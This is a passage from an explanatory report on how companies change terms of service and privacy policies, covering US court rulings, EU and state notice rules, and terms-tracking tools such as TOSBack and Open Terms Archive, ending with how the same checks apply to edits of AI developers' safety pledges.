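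Rytr's case didn't involve changed terms, but the same caution would affect cases that do. The FTC should be as able as before to charge a company with breaking a promise, including a promise to notify users, because that charge rests on deception. A charge of applying new terms retroactively rests on unfairness and would have to meet the higher standard. A case like Gateway's, with actual rentals and sales calls, might still meet it, but one like 1Health's, where the company had rewritten its policy but shared nothing, probably would not.

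### The FTC's own removals

In 2025 the FTC took down many of its earlier statements about technology companies. It removed more than 300 posts in March, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which relies on reporting by Wired. At least three more posts about AI disappeared in August and September, one about models whose trained parameters anyone can download and the other two about harms to consumers. The agency removed them "without explanation", according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Wired reported that taking down the March posts without preserving them might have broken federal laws on government records.

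The FTC can withdraw a policy openly. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the agency rescinded a policy requiring health apps to warn users when someone had breached their medical data. Companies and consumers then know that the agency has changed its position. When it silently removes a post, they have to guess whether it has abandoned the view or merely dislikes the post.

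Despite these removals, the 2024 warning was still on the FTC website on 30 May 2026. This doesn't prove that the current commissioners would act on the warning, and deleting it would not have changed Section 5.

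## When does a changed term bind users, and which laws require notice?

A company can comply with the consumer protection law that the FTC enforces and still have new terms that bind nobody. That law prohibits misleading people or treating them unfairly, but under contract law, whether the new terms bind users depends on whether they agreed to them. In the United States, most rulings on this question come from disputes over arbitration. A company adds a clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, a customer sues in court anyway, and the judge has to decide which version of the terms applies. The same reasoning should govern a clause about AI training, although courts have rarely had to consider one.

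### Posting new terms without notice

In the leading case, Talk America added four terms to its telephone customers' contract: extra charges, a class-action waiver, an arbitration clause and a clause choosing New York law. It posted the new contract on its website but, according to a customer named Douglas, never told him about it. The law firm Fenwick (2007) notes that he kept using the service for four years, unaware of the change. When he filed a class action, the trial court ordered him to arbitrate under the new contract.

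In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned that order. It treated the revised contract as an offer, and a customer cannot accept an offer he doesn't know about. Customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis", according to a passage quoted by Stanford CIS (2007), a law school centre on internet policy. Otherwise they would have to visit the site every day and compare the whole contract with their old copy. The court added that continued use might count as acceptance, but only after proper notice (Davis Wright Tremaine, *9th Circuit Issues Short Decision*, 2007).

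This undercuts clauses like Amazon Pay's, under which anyone who uses the site accepts whatever terms the company has posted there. But not every judge follows it. In 2026, a judge in Colorado held a photo service's user to new terms because her old ones had told her to check for updates.

*Rodman v. Safeway* tested whether customers can agree in advance to future changes. The courts read the terms of Safeway, a supermarket chain, as promising online shoppers the same prices as in its stores. Its change clause, quoted in the Northern District of California's *Rodman v. Safeway Inc* (2014), allowed it to amend the terms "with or without notice to you", but only for later orders. Safeway changed the terms in November 2011 and argued that people who ordered after that had accepted the new version.

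The Northern District of California rejected this because "consumers cannot assent to terms that do not yet exist". Even if the clause required shoppers to reread the terms before every order, their orders did not show agreement to a change that nobody had told them about. In *Rodman v Safeway* (2017), the Ninth Circuit said Safeway could cite no California authority for changing a consumer contract without any notice, and upheld a judgment of nearly $42 million.

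A customer who successfully challenges new terms is still bound by the old ones. In a later case against the credit bureau Experian, a customer named Stover had accepted terms in 2014 and visited the website again in 2018. The trial court thought that this visit put the 2018 terms into force. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because both parties must have notice of a change, but it still upheld the order sending Stover to arbitration, under the 2014 terms (Carlton Fields, *Ninth Circuit Holds That a Change of Terms Provision Cannot Bind Parties*).

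### Promises that one side can rewrite

Another argument against change clauses doesn't depend on notice. Blockbuster, a film rental company, had an arrangement with Facebook that displayed customers' rentals on their Facebook accounts. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued under a federal video privacy law, and Blockbuster invoked the arbitration clause in its terms. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.* (2009), a judge in the Northern District of Texas refused to enforce the arbitration clause.

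Blockbuster could amend its terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying an amendment to a dispute that had already begun. It could therefore have promised to arbitrate, waited to see how a case was going, and withdrawn the promise. Lawyers call such a promise illusory because it doesn't bind the person who makes it, and the other side owes nothing in return. Blockbuster's power to change the arbitration clause was enough to make the clause unenforceable, according to WilmerHale's *Blockbuster 'Illusory' Contract Re-Ignites Concerns over Enforceability of Online User Agreements*.

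The headline of Out-Law's *Blockbuster terms unenforceable because of unlimited right to amend* overstates the decision, in which one trial judge refused to enforce only the arbitration clause. A company can avoid the problem by stating that changes do not affect existing disputes. The argument that a clause is illusory because the company can change it also helps customers escape a clause more than it helps them hold a company to one. If a pledge not to train AI on customers' files is illusory because the company can delete it, customers cannot enforce it.

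### Email notice and continued use

Companies that send notice do better in court. In December 2012 the photo-sharing service Instagram emailed users about new terms taking effect on 19 January 2013, and posted notices on its blog and in their feeds. CDAS's *Instagram Beats Attempt At Class Action Over Change In Terms Of Use* points out that Instagram's original terms had promised an email about any material change. A California judge dismissed a class action over the new terms, and ZwillGen's *Amending Your Terms* (2014) credits Instagram partly for following the procedure in its own contract.

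The Ninth Circuit's *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026) went further in the company's favour. Tile makes small tracking devices, and the plaintiffs alleged that stalkers had used them to follow people. In October 2023 Tile emailed all account holders a link to its new terms under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". It warned that anyone who used the app on or after 26 November would be agreeing to them, but did not mention that the arbitration clause had changed.

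One plaintiff, Melissa Broad, found the email in her spam folder about three months later. Another, Jane Doe, never knew that Tile had sent it. Both used the app after the deadline, and Doe did so to find her alleged stalker's tracker. The court held that both had agreed to the new terms.

The judges asked whether a reasonably careful user would have known to look at the terms. They counted in Tile's favour that the email was clear and that people who register an email address should expect updates there, and against it that Tile could have shown a pop-up in the app but didn't. The court then judged acceptance by how the users' conduct would look to a reasonable company, not by what the users privately intended. Tile's earlier terms had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them", but the court decided that opening the app after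 such a warning was express agreement.

That last step reads the word "expressly" very loosely. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, also objects that the judges largely ignored the old contract's terms on how Tile could amend it, and did not consider dead addresses or blocked messages. The decision is not precedent, and the court explicitly declined to hold that a mass email is always enough.

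What users do after a notice can matter as much as the notice itself. In *Brooks v. WarnerMedia*, decided in November 2025, five former HBO Max subscribers disputed which of two arbitration providers would hear their claims. WarnerMedia had announced the switch by email and in pop-ups. The new terms bound three subscribers who had kept streaming, kept a subscription or clicked to accept, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HBO Max Users' Privacy Claims Divided Between Arbitration Providers* (2025). The other two had let their subscriptions lapse before the change, and their claims stayed with the old provider.

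Five months after the Tile decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Thermo Fisher, a laboratory equipment maker that had sent four emails to an employee named Rickes. The emails presented an arbitration agreement that he would accept by not opting out within 45 days. The company's records did not show that he had opened any of them. The court held that "silence alone does not constitute assent" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). According to Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026), his continued employment did not amount to consent either.

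The Tile and Thermo Fisher decisions probably differ because Tile named an act that would count as acceptance and the users then performed it, while Thermo Fisher relied on Rickes doing nothing. The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the test is whether people read their email.

A company also needs a valid original agreement before it can amend the terms, because the clause that allows changes is part of that agreement. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit twice refused to enforce sign-in wraps, which place a link to the terms near a sign-up button, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

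### Photobucket's dormant accounts

A federal trial court in Colorado decided *Pierce v. Photobucket*, the case closest to the AI disputes, on 10 March 2026. Photobucket is an old photo hosting service that most of its users have left. According to Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, the plaintiffs allege that it once had more than 100 million users and 13 billion images, and that its chief executive announced plans in 2024 to license the archive to AI companies.

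That year Photobucket emailed its old users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Those who clicked a link, even to delete an account, were shown new terms that allowed the company to derive biometric information, such as facial measurements, from their photos for AI purposes. Photobucket claimed the right to sell that information unless users opted out within 45 days of 22 July 2024. It says it has not sold any.

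Goldman explains in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* that the court reached different results for different users. Pierce had accepted the 2008 terms, under which "continued use" meant acceptance, but his last login was in 2014. Leaving photos on a server for ten years was not continued use, so the 2024 terms did not bind him. Another user, Cumming, won for similar reasons. But Niki Hughes, who had last logged in by 2011, lost. Her 2006 terms "advised" her to check the website for changes, and the court held that she should have done so even 13 years after she stopped logging in.

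Goldman calls this ruling "wild" and doubts that most judges would follow it. Pierce's contract also told him to review the terms regularly, and the court did not hold that against him. Hughes had admitted receiving emails about the change, which may have counted against her, but the Colorado court's stated reasoning conflicts with *Douglas*, which it did not have to follow because it is outside the Ninth Circuit.

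The court has not decided whether Photobucket's plans were lawful. It allowed the plaintiffs to seek an order against the company but not damages, and paused the rest of the case while Hughes arbitrates part of her claim.

### Four European rules

European Union law places more limits on the change clause itself and requires notice more directly. Four laws matter most.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it demands |
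|---|---|---|
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive, 1993 | Consumers | A valid reason stated in the contract or, in an open-ended contract, reasonable notice and freedom to leave |
| Digital Content Directive, Article 19, applied since 2022 | Consumers | For changes to the service: a valid reason stated in the contract, no extra cost and clear notice |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 3, applied since 2020 | Businesses that reach consumers through a platform | At least 15 days' notice, in a form the business can keep |
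| Digital Services Act, Article 14, applied fully since 2024 | All users of online intermediaries, including hosting services | Notice of any significant change to the terms |

The 1993 directive lists unilateral change clauses among terms that may be unfair, so a court decides in each case whether the clause creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. An unfair clause does not bind the consumer, so a change made under it has no contractual basis.

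Article 19 covers changes to the digital service, not to the wording of the contract. If a change harms a consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer normally has 30 days to leave without charge. Adding a training clause without changing the product may not trigger this rule.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation has the firmest notice deadline. A change that breaches the notice rule is void, and platforms generally may not impose retroactive changes on business users. The regulation covers social media services through which businesses offer goods to consumers. A preview page may not count as notice in a form that a business can keep, because the platform can take the page down, as Meta did in November 2026.

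The Digital Services Act has the widest reach, but its Article 14 sets no minimum notice period and gives users no right to refuse a change.

All four appear to be in force in December 2026, although the Platform-to-Business Regulation may be repealed. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, on the grounds that newer laws had superseded the regulation (SCL, *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*). Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* presents the repeals as consolidation rather than a loss of protection. That is doubtful for notice periods, because the Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the regulation's 15-day notice period.

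The proposed repeal of the P2B Regulation is part of a wider digital omnibus package, and there is no sign that the package has become law. It was still before two parliamentary committees in the spring, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A separate digital omnibus, which the EU adopted in 2026, amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator. One obstacle to the repeal is that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation, according to Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026).

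### State privacy laws in the US

No general federal statute in the United States requires companies to announce changes to a privacy policy, but some states do. Colorado's rule, *Changes to a Privacy Notice* in the Code of Colorado Regulations, begins: "A Controller shall notify Consumers of material changes to a privacy notice." A controller is a company that decides how and why to use personal data. It must send the notice "in a manner by which the Controller regularly interacts with Consumers". A new purpose for using data can be a material change.

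If the change amounts to a "secondary use", broadly one incompatible with the original purpose, the company needs consent, not just notice, before applying it to data it already holds. A draft of Colorado's rules also required 15 days' advance notice, but the state dropped that from the final version in 2023, according to Fox Rothschild's *The Colorado Privacy Act* (2023).

Connecticut's governor signed similar amendments in June 2025, and they took effect on 1 July 2026. Section 9 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) applies to "any retroactive material change to the controller's privacy notice or practices". A company making such a change must notify affected consumers, using "all reasonable electronic measures", and give them a reasonable opportunity to "withdraw consent to any further and materially different collection, processing or transfer" of data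 it already has. Because the section covers practices, these duties apply even if the company doesn't change its privacy notice.

The same section requires consent for "any material new purpose" that is neither reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes nor compatible with them. One factor is what the consumer reasonably expected when the company collected the data. Privacy notices must also disclose whether the company uses personal data "for the purpose of training large language models" and state the month and year of their latest update. The disclosure rule would not cover a company that trained only an image generator, though the rule on new purposes could still apply.

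Both laws protect only personal data. They cover family photographs but may not cover a designer's unreleased logo. Individuals can't sue under either law, so enforcement depends on state officials.

### A photo service adds a training clause

Suppose Maria uses a photo service whose terms let it only store and display her pictures. The service adds a clause permitting AI training and posts the new version without sending an email. Maria doesn't notice and keeps uploading photos.

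If she lives in California, *Douglas* and *Rodman* suggest that the clause does not bind her, even for the later uploads, because she had no notice of it. The old terms still apply, and training on her photos would breach them. She might still have to show what she had lost and, if the old terms required arbitration, bring her claim there. If the old terms had granted a broad licence to improve the service, defeating the new clause might gain her little. In another state, a judge who agreed with the Hughes ruling might hold her to the new clause if the old terms included an instruction to check for changes.

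In Colorado or Connecticut, the company would probably have broken state law by posting the clause without sending users a message, if it is large enough for the law to apply. It would also probably need consent to train on the 3,000 photos she had already uploaded, since few people store family pictures expecting them to be used for training. The company could argue that training is compatible with running a photo service, especially if the model only improves the service's search function.

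If Maria lives in Ireland, the company has probably breached Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, because a new right to train on people's photos is a significant change. She could also argue that the change clause is unfair if it allowed changes without a stated reason or reasonable notice. Article 19 would help her only if the service itself changed. The 15-day rule would not protect her as a consumer, but it could protect a photographer who sold prints to the public through the same site. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must also inform people before using their personal data for a new purpose, and must have a legal basis for that use.

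An email would improve the company's position everywhere, but more in some states than in others. In California, after the Tile decision, a clear email followed by Maria's next login might be enough to bind her. In Colorado and Connecticut, the email would satisfy the duty to notify, but not any requirement to get consent for the older photos.

### The companies' case for flexibility

Companies have to change their terms when they add features or the law changes, and asking everyone to consent again is difficult, mainly because many people never answer. Goldman thinks it is "difficult or impossible" to make new terms bind every user who has stopped visiting the site.

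The rules already give companies some flexibility. The European directives allow changes for a valid reason stated in the contract, and the Platform-to-Business Regulation waives its notice period when a legal duty or an urgent security threat requires a faster change. Colorado requires notice only for material changes, and even the Ninth Circuit does not require an email to describe every revision.

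The rules give less weight to how hard it is to get fresh consent when a company wants to use old data in a new way. Photobucket could reach its former users by email, but most of the value of its archive lay in photos whose owners were unlikely to reply. Treating their silence as permission would have let the company use those photos without the consent it had failed to get. A company can instead leave old data under the old terms, as Anthropic largely did in 2025.

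That approach has a drawback, because the company must know which version each person accepted and when. Photobucket could not determine when some of its users had opened or last used their accounts, and WarnerMedia ended up with customers under two sets of arbitration rules.

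## How do TOSBack and later trackers find changes, and what do they miss?

Anyone who wants to rely on the old terms needs a copy of them. Terms trackers automatically save successive versions of companies' terms and show the differences. TOSBack, an early tracker, launched after a dispute over Facebook's terms in 2009.

### Facebook's 2009 terms and the launch of TOSBack

Facebook changed its terms on 4 February 2009, according to Scientific American's *Debate over who owns your Facebook info continues*. The old terms gave the company a licence to users' content that would "automatically expire" if they removed the content. Facebook deleted the sentence about expiry, which ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook's Latest About-Face* quotes. This left an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence that no longer ended when a user left.

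One of Facebook's lawyers announced the new terms on the company's blog that day. The post linked to them but did not mention the change to the licence, and Facebook sent no email, according to FindLaw. The old terms had allowed Facebook to make changes without notice, as Reason (2009) pointed out.

Eleven days later, *Facebook's New Terms Of Service* (2009), a post on the consumer blog Consumerist, exposed the deletion and summed up the company's position as "We Can Do Anything We Want With Your Content. Forever." Users formed protest groups on Facebook, one with 100,000 members. Facebook argued that it had only clarified the terms and that users' privacy settings still took priority, but it withdrew the new version within days.

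Some coverage overstated the change by confusing a licence with ownership. ABC News' *Facebook Scandal Version 2.0* (2009) told readers that Facebook now owned their information forever. Adobe faced the same confusion 15 years later. But the critics were right that the deleted sentence had protected people who left. The dispute was separate from the FTC's later case against Facebook, which concerned privacy settings.

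EFF cited this revolt when it launched TOSBack that June. The site showed the old and new versions of a policy side by side, highlighted additions and deletions, and offered a feed of changes. It covered 44 policies, according to Willison (*TOSBack*).

Plagiarism Today liked TOSBack but complained of its "hair trigger", because it had flagged changes as minor as a new postal address in Facebook's privacy policy and a new date in YouTube's. When Google heavily revised the terms of its Blogger service, TOSBack highlighted the differences but did not explain them.

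EFF later shared the project with Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a volunteer group that rates how well companies' terms respect users' rights. One of its members, Jimm Stout, maintained the third version of TOSBack. Since October 2020, Open Terms Archive has supplied the changes that TOSBack displays. It has also imported TOSBack's records and calls the tracker its "ancestor".

### How Open Terms Archive records a change

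Open Terms Archive is free software that any organisation can run on its own server to track a collection of documents. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes the process:

1. A contributor writes a short file, called a declaration, that gives the service's name, the type of document, its web address and the part of the page that contains the terms.
2. The software downloads the page on a schedule, in most collections twice a day.
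3. It stores the raw page as a snapshot.
4. It extracts the declared part of the page, leaving out menus, footers and cookie banners. It then removes adverts and anything else that changes by itself, such as tracking codes inside links.
5. If the remaining text differs from the last saved version, it saves a new version with the date and time.
6. It publishes the versions, so that anyone can compare them or download the whole history.

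The first step takes some skill. Volunteers have to inspect the page's code to find the section with the terms, then test their declaration before submitting it, according to Open Terms Archive's *How to track new terms*. If a declaration has a mistake, such as a missing paragraph, maintainers can correct it and extract the full text from the raw snapshots.

The result is a diff, a display of exactly which words a company added or removed. In a common format, a minus sign marks old text and a plus sign marks new text. Part of Adobe's edit of February 2024 would look like this:

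```
- We will only access, view, or listen to your Content ...
+ We may access, view, or listen to your Content ...
+ through both automated and manual methods ...
```

A reader can see at once that "will only" has become "may", a change that would be hard to notice in a document of several thousand words. But this excerpt leaves out the limits that Adobe kept in the same sentence, so the edit looks broader than it was. A diff shows readers where to look, but they still need to read the surrounding text to judge an edit's effect.

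### Which companies the archive covers

Open Terms Archive's *Collections* listed the following among its active collections in June 2026.

| Collection | Services | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Contrib: many industries, maintained by volunteers | 380 | 818 |
| France: largest services used there | 122 | 259 |
| Generative AI Contrib: AI services, maintained by volunteers | 48 | 141 |
| Platform Governance Archive: major social media | 25 | 116 |
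| GenAI Governance Archive: major AI providers | 11 | 56 |

Two of these collections specialise in generative AI. The volunteer collection began in September 2023 as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po, a French university. Researchers at the University of Bremen started the other on 11 November 2025, and Open Terms Archive has since raised the number of services in it to 12.

The European Commission has also run its own copy of the software since December 2023, which feeds a public database of platforms' terms, according to Open Terms Archive. Because companies may show different terms in different countries, Open Terms Archive also tracks 23 large platforms and search engines from servers in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. It checks about 200 documents from each country.

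Even so, 380 services is a tiny part of the web. A small photo service like Maria's probably wouldn't be in any collection unless one of its users added it.

### How a tracker can miss a change

A declaration depends on the layout of a page. If a company redesigns the page, the software may still download it but fail to find the terms. If the company moves the document, there may be nothing to download. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* calls the first kind of document "unextractable" and the second "unreachable". Researchers have had trouble with moved documents too. *PolicyLR* (2024) reports that the current addresses of several popular apps' privacy policies did not exist in 2017.

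Someone has to notice each failure and repair the declaration. Stored snapshots help after a redesign, but not if the software never downloaded the page. Volunteers do much of this repair work, and public donations are small. At one point Open Terms Archive had raised about €4,000 through its donations page and had €904 left. It also has other support, including from a French ministry and the University of Bremen.

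Some websites also block automated visitors. ConductAtlas, the commercial tracker that follows Zoom's terms, promises to check "daily where we can". For *ConsentDiff at Scale*, Guo (2025) visited 2,400 websites monthly for nine months and obtained the text of the privacy policy on 92.4% of visits. Missing about one visit in 13 does little harm to a study of general trends, but it could mean finding a particular edit a month late.

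Other pages arrive nearly empty and load their text by running scripts in the visitor's browser. Open Terms Archive doesn't run scripts by default, so a contributor who doesn't realise that a page needs them could end up tracking a nearly empty page.

Terms spread over several documents are harder to track, because a tracker can work perfectly and still miss a change. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, found that 20.3% of websites had a privacy policy that linked to at least one other privacy policy. Even a person can have difficulty finding all the relevant documents. AIAL, an AI accountability research lab in Dublin, examined the terms of six AI services and found that Google's terms for Gemini linked to a list of further terms, where the entry for Gemini led back to the same page.

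Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* that AI companies have also moved material out of their main policies. In February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights to a separate addendum. Mistral moved details of its outside service providers to another part of its website. A tracker that followed only the main policy would have shown a large deletion on the day of the move, even though users might have lost nothing, and would have missed any later edits to the moved text.

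Trackers also record changes that don't affect the terms. On 18 July 2026 ConductAtlas logged a change to Zoom's terms after Zoom renamed a link in the page's menu from "API Services" to "AI Services". ConductAtlas correctly noted that the terms themselves had not changed and rated the event low severity, but its entry still counted one modified sentence and gave 18 July as the effective date. Three years after the dispute over Zoom's AI clauses, anyone who saw only the alert could easily have thought Zoom had changed its terms on AI again.

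The software made 383,796 entries in one year in Terms of Service; Didn't Read's own collection, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tosdr-versions*. That is more than 1,000 a day. Many were probably first copies, technical updates or noise, but a volunteer looking for one important edit would have had to search through all of them.

Tracking is therefore of little use unless someone reads the changes. For *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Naidu (2026) read the changes recorded during 2025 and found a pattern that no single diff would have revealed. Large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training, including people's interactions with AI products, and their policies differed between jurisdictions.

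### Did a tracker catch the Zoom and Adobe edits?

Truth or Fiction dated Zoom's AI clauses using a web archive, which had captured them four months before Stack Diary's article. But general web archives store pages without alerting anyone to changes.

No terms tracker appears to have publicly flagged Zoom's edit before Stack Diary did, or Adobe's before the company's own prompt to users. Open Terms Archive's Contrib collection was running during both edits and may have recorded them, but the project's public summary gives the number of services it tracks but not their names. The project's first AI collection started too late to record Zoom's edit.

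If the collection did hold the edits, they were in a public record for months without anyone publicising them. Facebook's 2009 change, made before TOSBack existed, became widely known after 11 days because a blogger read the terms. The public did not first hear of the change from a tracker in any of the three cases, though three cases are too few to show that trackers make no difference.

### Unity's record of its own terms

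A company can also publish the history of its terms itself. Unity, which makes software for building video games, did so in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store files and track changes to them. If Unity updated its terms, they also let developers keep using the current year's release under the previous version (the "Prior Terms").

On 12 September 2023 Unity announced a Runtime Fee, a charge based on how many times people installed a game. It was due to start in 2024 and could apply to games already on sale. Developers who looked for the terms they had originally accepted found that the repository holding them was gone. A Reddit user called Darkfrost found that Unity had removed the repository in June 2022 and the Prior Terms clause on 3 April 2023, and App2Top summarised the findings.

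The first date is probably slightly wrong, since GamerBraves found that a web archive had last captured the repository on 16 July 2022. The second date fits the contract versions that *Unity followup* (2023) compared. The October 2022 terms still had a similar clause, but the April 2023 terms did not.

Many developers took the missing repository as evidence of bad faith. Game World Observer reported that Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, pointed to the Reddit post when it announced that it would move its next game to other software. Unity told Kerr (2023), a journalist at the trade site Game Developer, that it had removed the repository because "views were so low". A spokesperson later added that the terms themselves had always been available on Unity's website.

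The dates partly support Unity's explanation. Unity kept the clause when it revised the terms in October 2022, after the repository had disappeared, so it probably did not remove the repository as the first step in a plan to delete the clause. But low traffic is a poor reason to discard such a record, because few people need old terms until a dispute makes them important. The current terms on the website were no substitute, because developers wanted to know what had changed.

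Unity restored the repository during the dispute. The Unity page lists versions going back to 28 June 2016, including the two issued while the repository was missing. Unity also wrote into the contract a promise that developers could stay on the terms for their version of the software for as long as they kept using that version. According to Unity (2024), the company cancelled the fee in September 2024 and posted the revised terms to the repository the next month.

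Unity's restored repository is useful, and more than most companies offer. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms, found that only Grok gave users access to earlier versions of its terms. Even Grok's company could meet its duty to notify most users by changing the date at the top of the document. But a company that hosts its own archive can take it down, as Unity did, or leave out a version. Outsiders can check such an archive only against independent copies, which in Unity's case came from a web archive.

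### What a million privacy policies show

Independent archives also let researchers study changes across the web. Amos and colleagues started with 541,616 websites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019, and kept the English-language ones. Their software opened old copies of each site's homepage in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, and downloaded any privacy policy linked there. A second program, trained on examples the researchers had labelled by hand, discarded documents that were not privacy policies. In a test, about 98% of the documents it accepted were privacy policies.

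The researchers collected 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites and, inspired by TOSBack, put them in a GitHub repository where anyone can compare versions. They found that the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Companies revised their policies most often in the first half of 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. In that period, policies that mentioned the law's concepts were an average of 136 lines longer than their previous versions, compared with 15 lines for the rest.

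The method is better at showing broad trends than at catching silent edits. The researchers kept at most one copy of each policy from each half of the year, so they could miss a change that a company reversed within weeks, as Facebook did in 2009. When they counted updates, they also ignored any new version that was more than 95% similar to the last, so deleting one important sentence from a long policy would not have counted.

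The study also compared policies with what websites did. In 2019 only 25.8% of policies mentioned web beacons, tiny hidden images that can track visitors, although another research team had found them on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Some companies may have explained them in a linked policy, but even a complete history of a company's policies can omit some of what the company does.

Tao and colleagues studied far fewer companies in much more detail. They collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies, up to August 2025, and used software to match each sentence with the most similar one in the next version. They found 3,463 edits this way, which two of the researchers sorted by subject. The largest group concerned the data companies collect from users. Revisions often coincided with new products.

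Some of the smallest edits weakened a commitment. Mistral wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, then changed this to "good practices". In its European policy, OpenAI removed "may" from a statement about aggregating people's data, which made the statement firmer, and later restored the word. Software that ranked edits by length would place all of these near the bottom.

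### Can language models do the reading?

Language models could help with this problem, because they can judge what a sentence means as well as how many words have changed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared them with older tools. One of these, PolicyChecker, scored 68.7% on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. All but one combination of model and instructions scored higher. The models also recognised requirements that a policy only implied, which older tools tended to miss because they relied on familiar phrases.

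*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used models to classify a larger collection of 447 documents from the European Commission's database, covering 31 very large platforms and search engines. Both studies tested how well models interpret a document, but not whether they can pick out the one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones.

Guo's study came closer to that task. The software matched each clause of a policy with its counterpart from the previous month, using both wording and meaning, and measured how much had changed. Most of its errors occurred in major redesigns and in pages with a lot of repeated standard text. The errors in redesigns matter because a company that rewrites its whole policy may change something important in the process. Guo therefore trusted overall trends more than the history of any single clause.

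Some trackers already use models to explain changes to the public. A service called Terms Watch publishes AI-generated summaries of edits recorded in several of Open Terms Archive's collections, according to Open Terms Archive. ConductAtlas labels its summary of Zoom's terms as "generated by a model" and "not read by a person". Such summaries can reduce the text to an amount people might read, but a mistake in one can start a false alarm. ConductAtlas's apparently mistaken entry of May 2026 on Zoom's terms could have done so.

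## What do these episodes suggest about checking edits to AI safety pledges?

AI developers publish safety pledges on web pages that they can edit as freely as their terms of service. In these pledges, they state what they will or will not do to limit risks from their models. The most detailed pledges are safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a framework, a company lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if tests find them. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, each of the major US developers promised governments that it would keep a framework and follow it, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group.

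Anyone can check an edited pledge the same way as edited terms, by finding the old text, comparing the wording, and looking separately at what the company did. The legal protections are much weaker for pledges, because usually no other party can hold the company to them.

### Terms and pledges compared

| Question | Terms of service | Safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the promise? | Users who accept the contract | The public, and sometimes governments |
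| Who relies on it? | The same users | Governments, business customers, employees and investors |
| Whom does an edit affect? | Mostly users and people who appear in their data | Anyone the model could harm, including people who have never used it |
| Whom must the company tell? | Users, under some contracts and laws | Nobody, unless one of the newer AI laws or codes applies |
| Who can sue? | Users, though often only in arbitration, and regulators | Usually only a public authority |

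Most pledges are not contracts. Douglas could rely on his old telephone contract because Talk America had never told him about the new one, but a member of the public who read a safety framework last year has no agreement to rely on. Customers can enforce a pledge if the company also writes it into their contract, as Adobe did with its promise about training generative AI, but this benefits only those customers.

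A Zoom customer who disliked the terms could switch to another service, but the people at risk from a weakened AI safety pledge may not be customers. Suppose a developer drops a promise to test its models for hacking skills, and a criminal later uses one of the models to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients could not have protected themselves by cancelling a subscription, and they may never have heard of the developer.

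Public pressure is probably also less reliable for AI safety pledges than for terms of service. A weaker safety framework slightly raises a risk that everyone shares, so no group has as strong a reason to read it closely as news publishers had to read Meta's terms. This is an inference from a handful of disputes, and some edits to safety pledges have drawn quick criticism.

Retroactive changes are also harder to define for pledges. A change to the terms for personal data is retroactive if it applies to data the company collected before the edit, but a pledge mostly concerns future conduct. The closest equivalent may be a company relaxing the strict safeguards on a model it has already released.

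Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a safety pledge. An AI developer may need to replace a test that has become too easy for its models, whereas a photo service doesn't make anyone safer by dropping a promise not to share photos. A framework that never changes could even be a bad sign. A checker therefore can't learn much from the number of edits and has to judge whether each one weakened a protection.

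### How long edits took to surface

The dates in the Zoom, Adobe and Meta disputes show roughly how quickly the public notices an edit and how quickly the company then backs down.

| Case | From edit to public notice | From public notice to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2023 | About 128 days (31 March to 6 August) | 1 day to the first amendment, 5 days to the new terms |
| Adobe, 2024 | About 110 days (17 February to 6 June) | 12 days to the rewritten terms |
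| Meta, 2026 | Unknown, but the first report came 15 days before the start date | 1 day to the first revision, 8 days to the postponement, 21 days to the removal of the preview |

The Adobe figures start from the company's first blog post about the dispute, but complaints had begun slightly earlier. The word "reversal" also somewhat overstates what the companies did, since Zoom kept its rights over service-generated data, Adobe kept its access to files in its cloud, and Meta described its change as paused.

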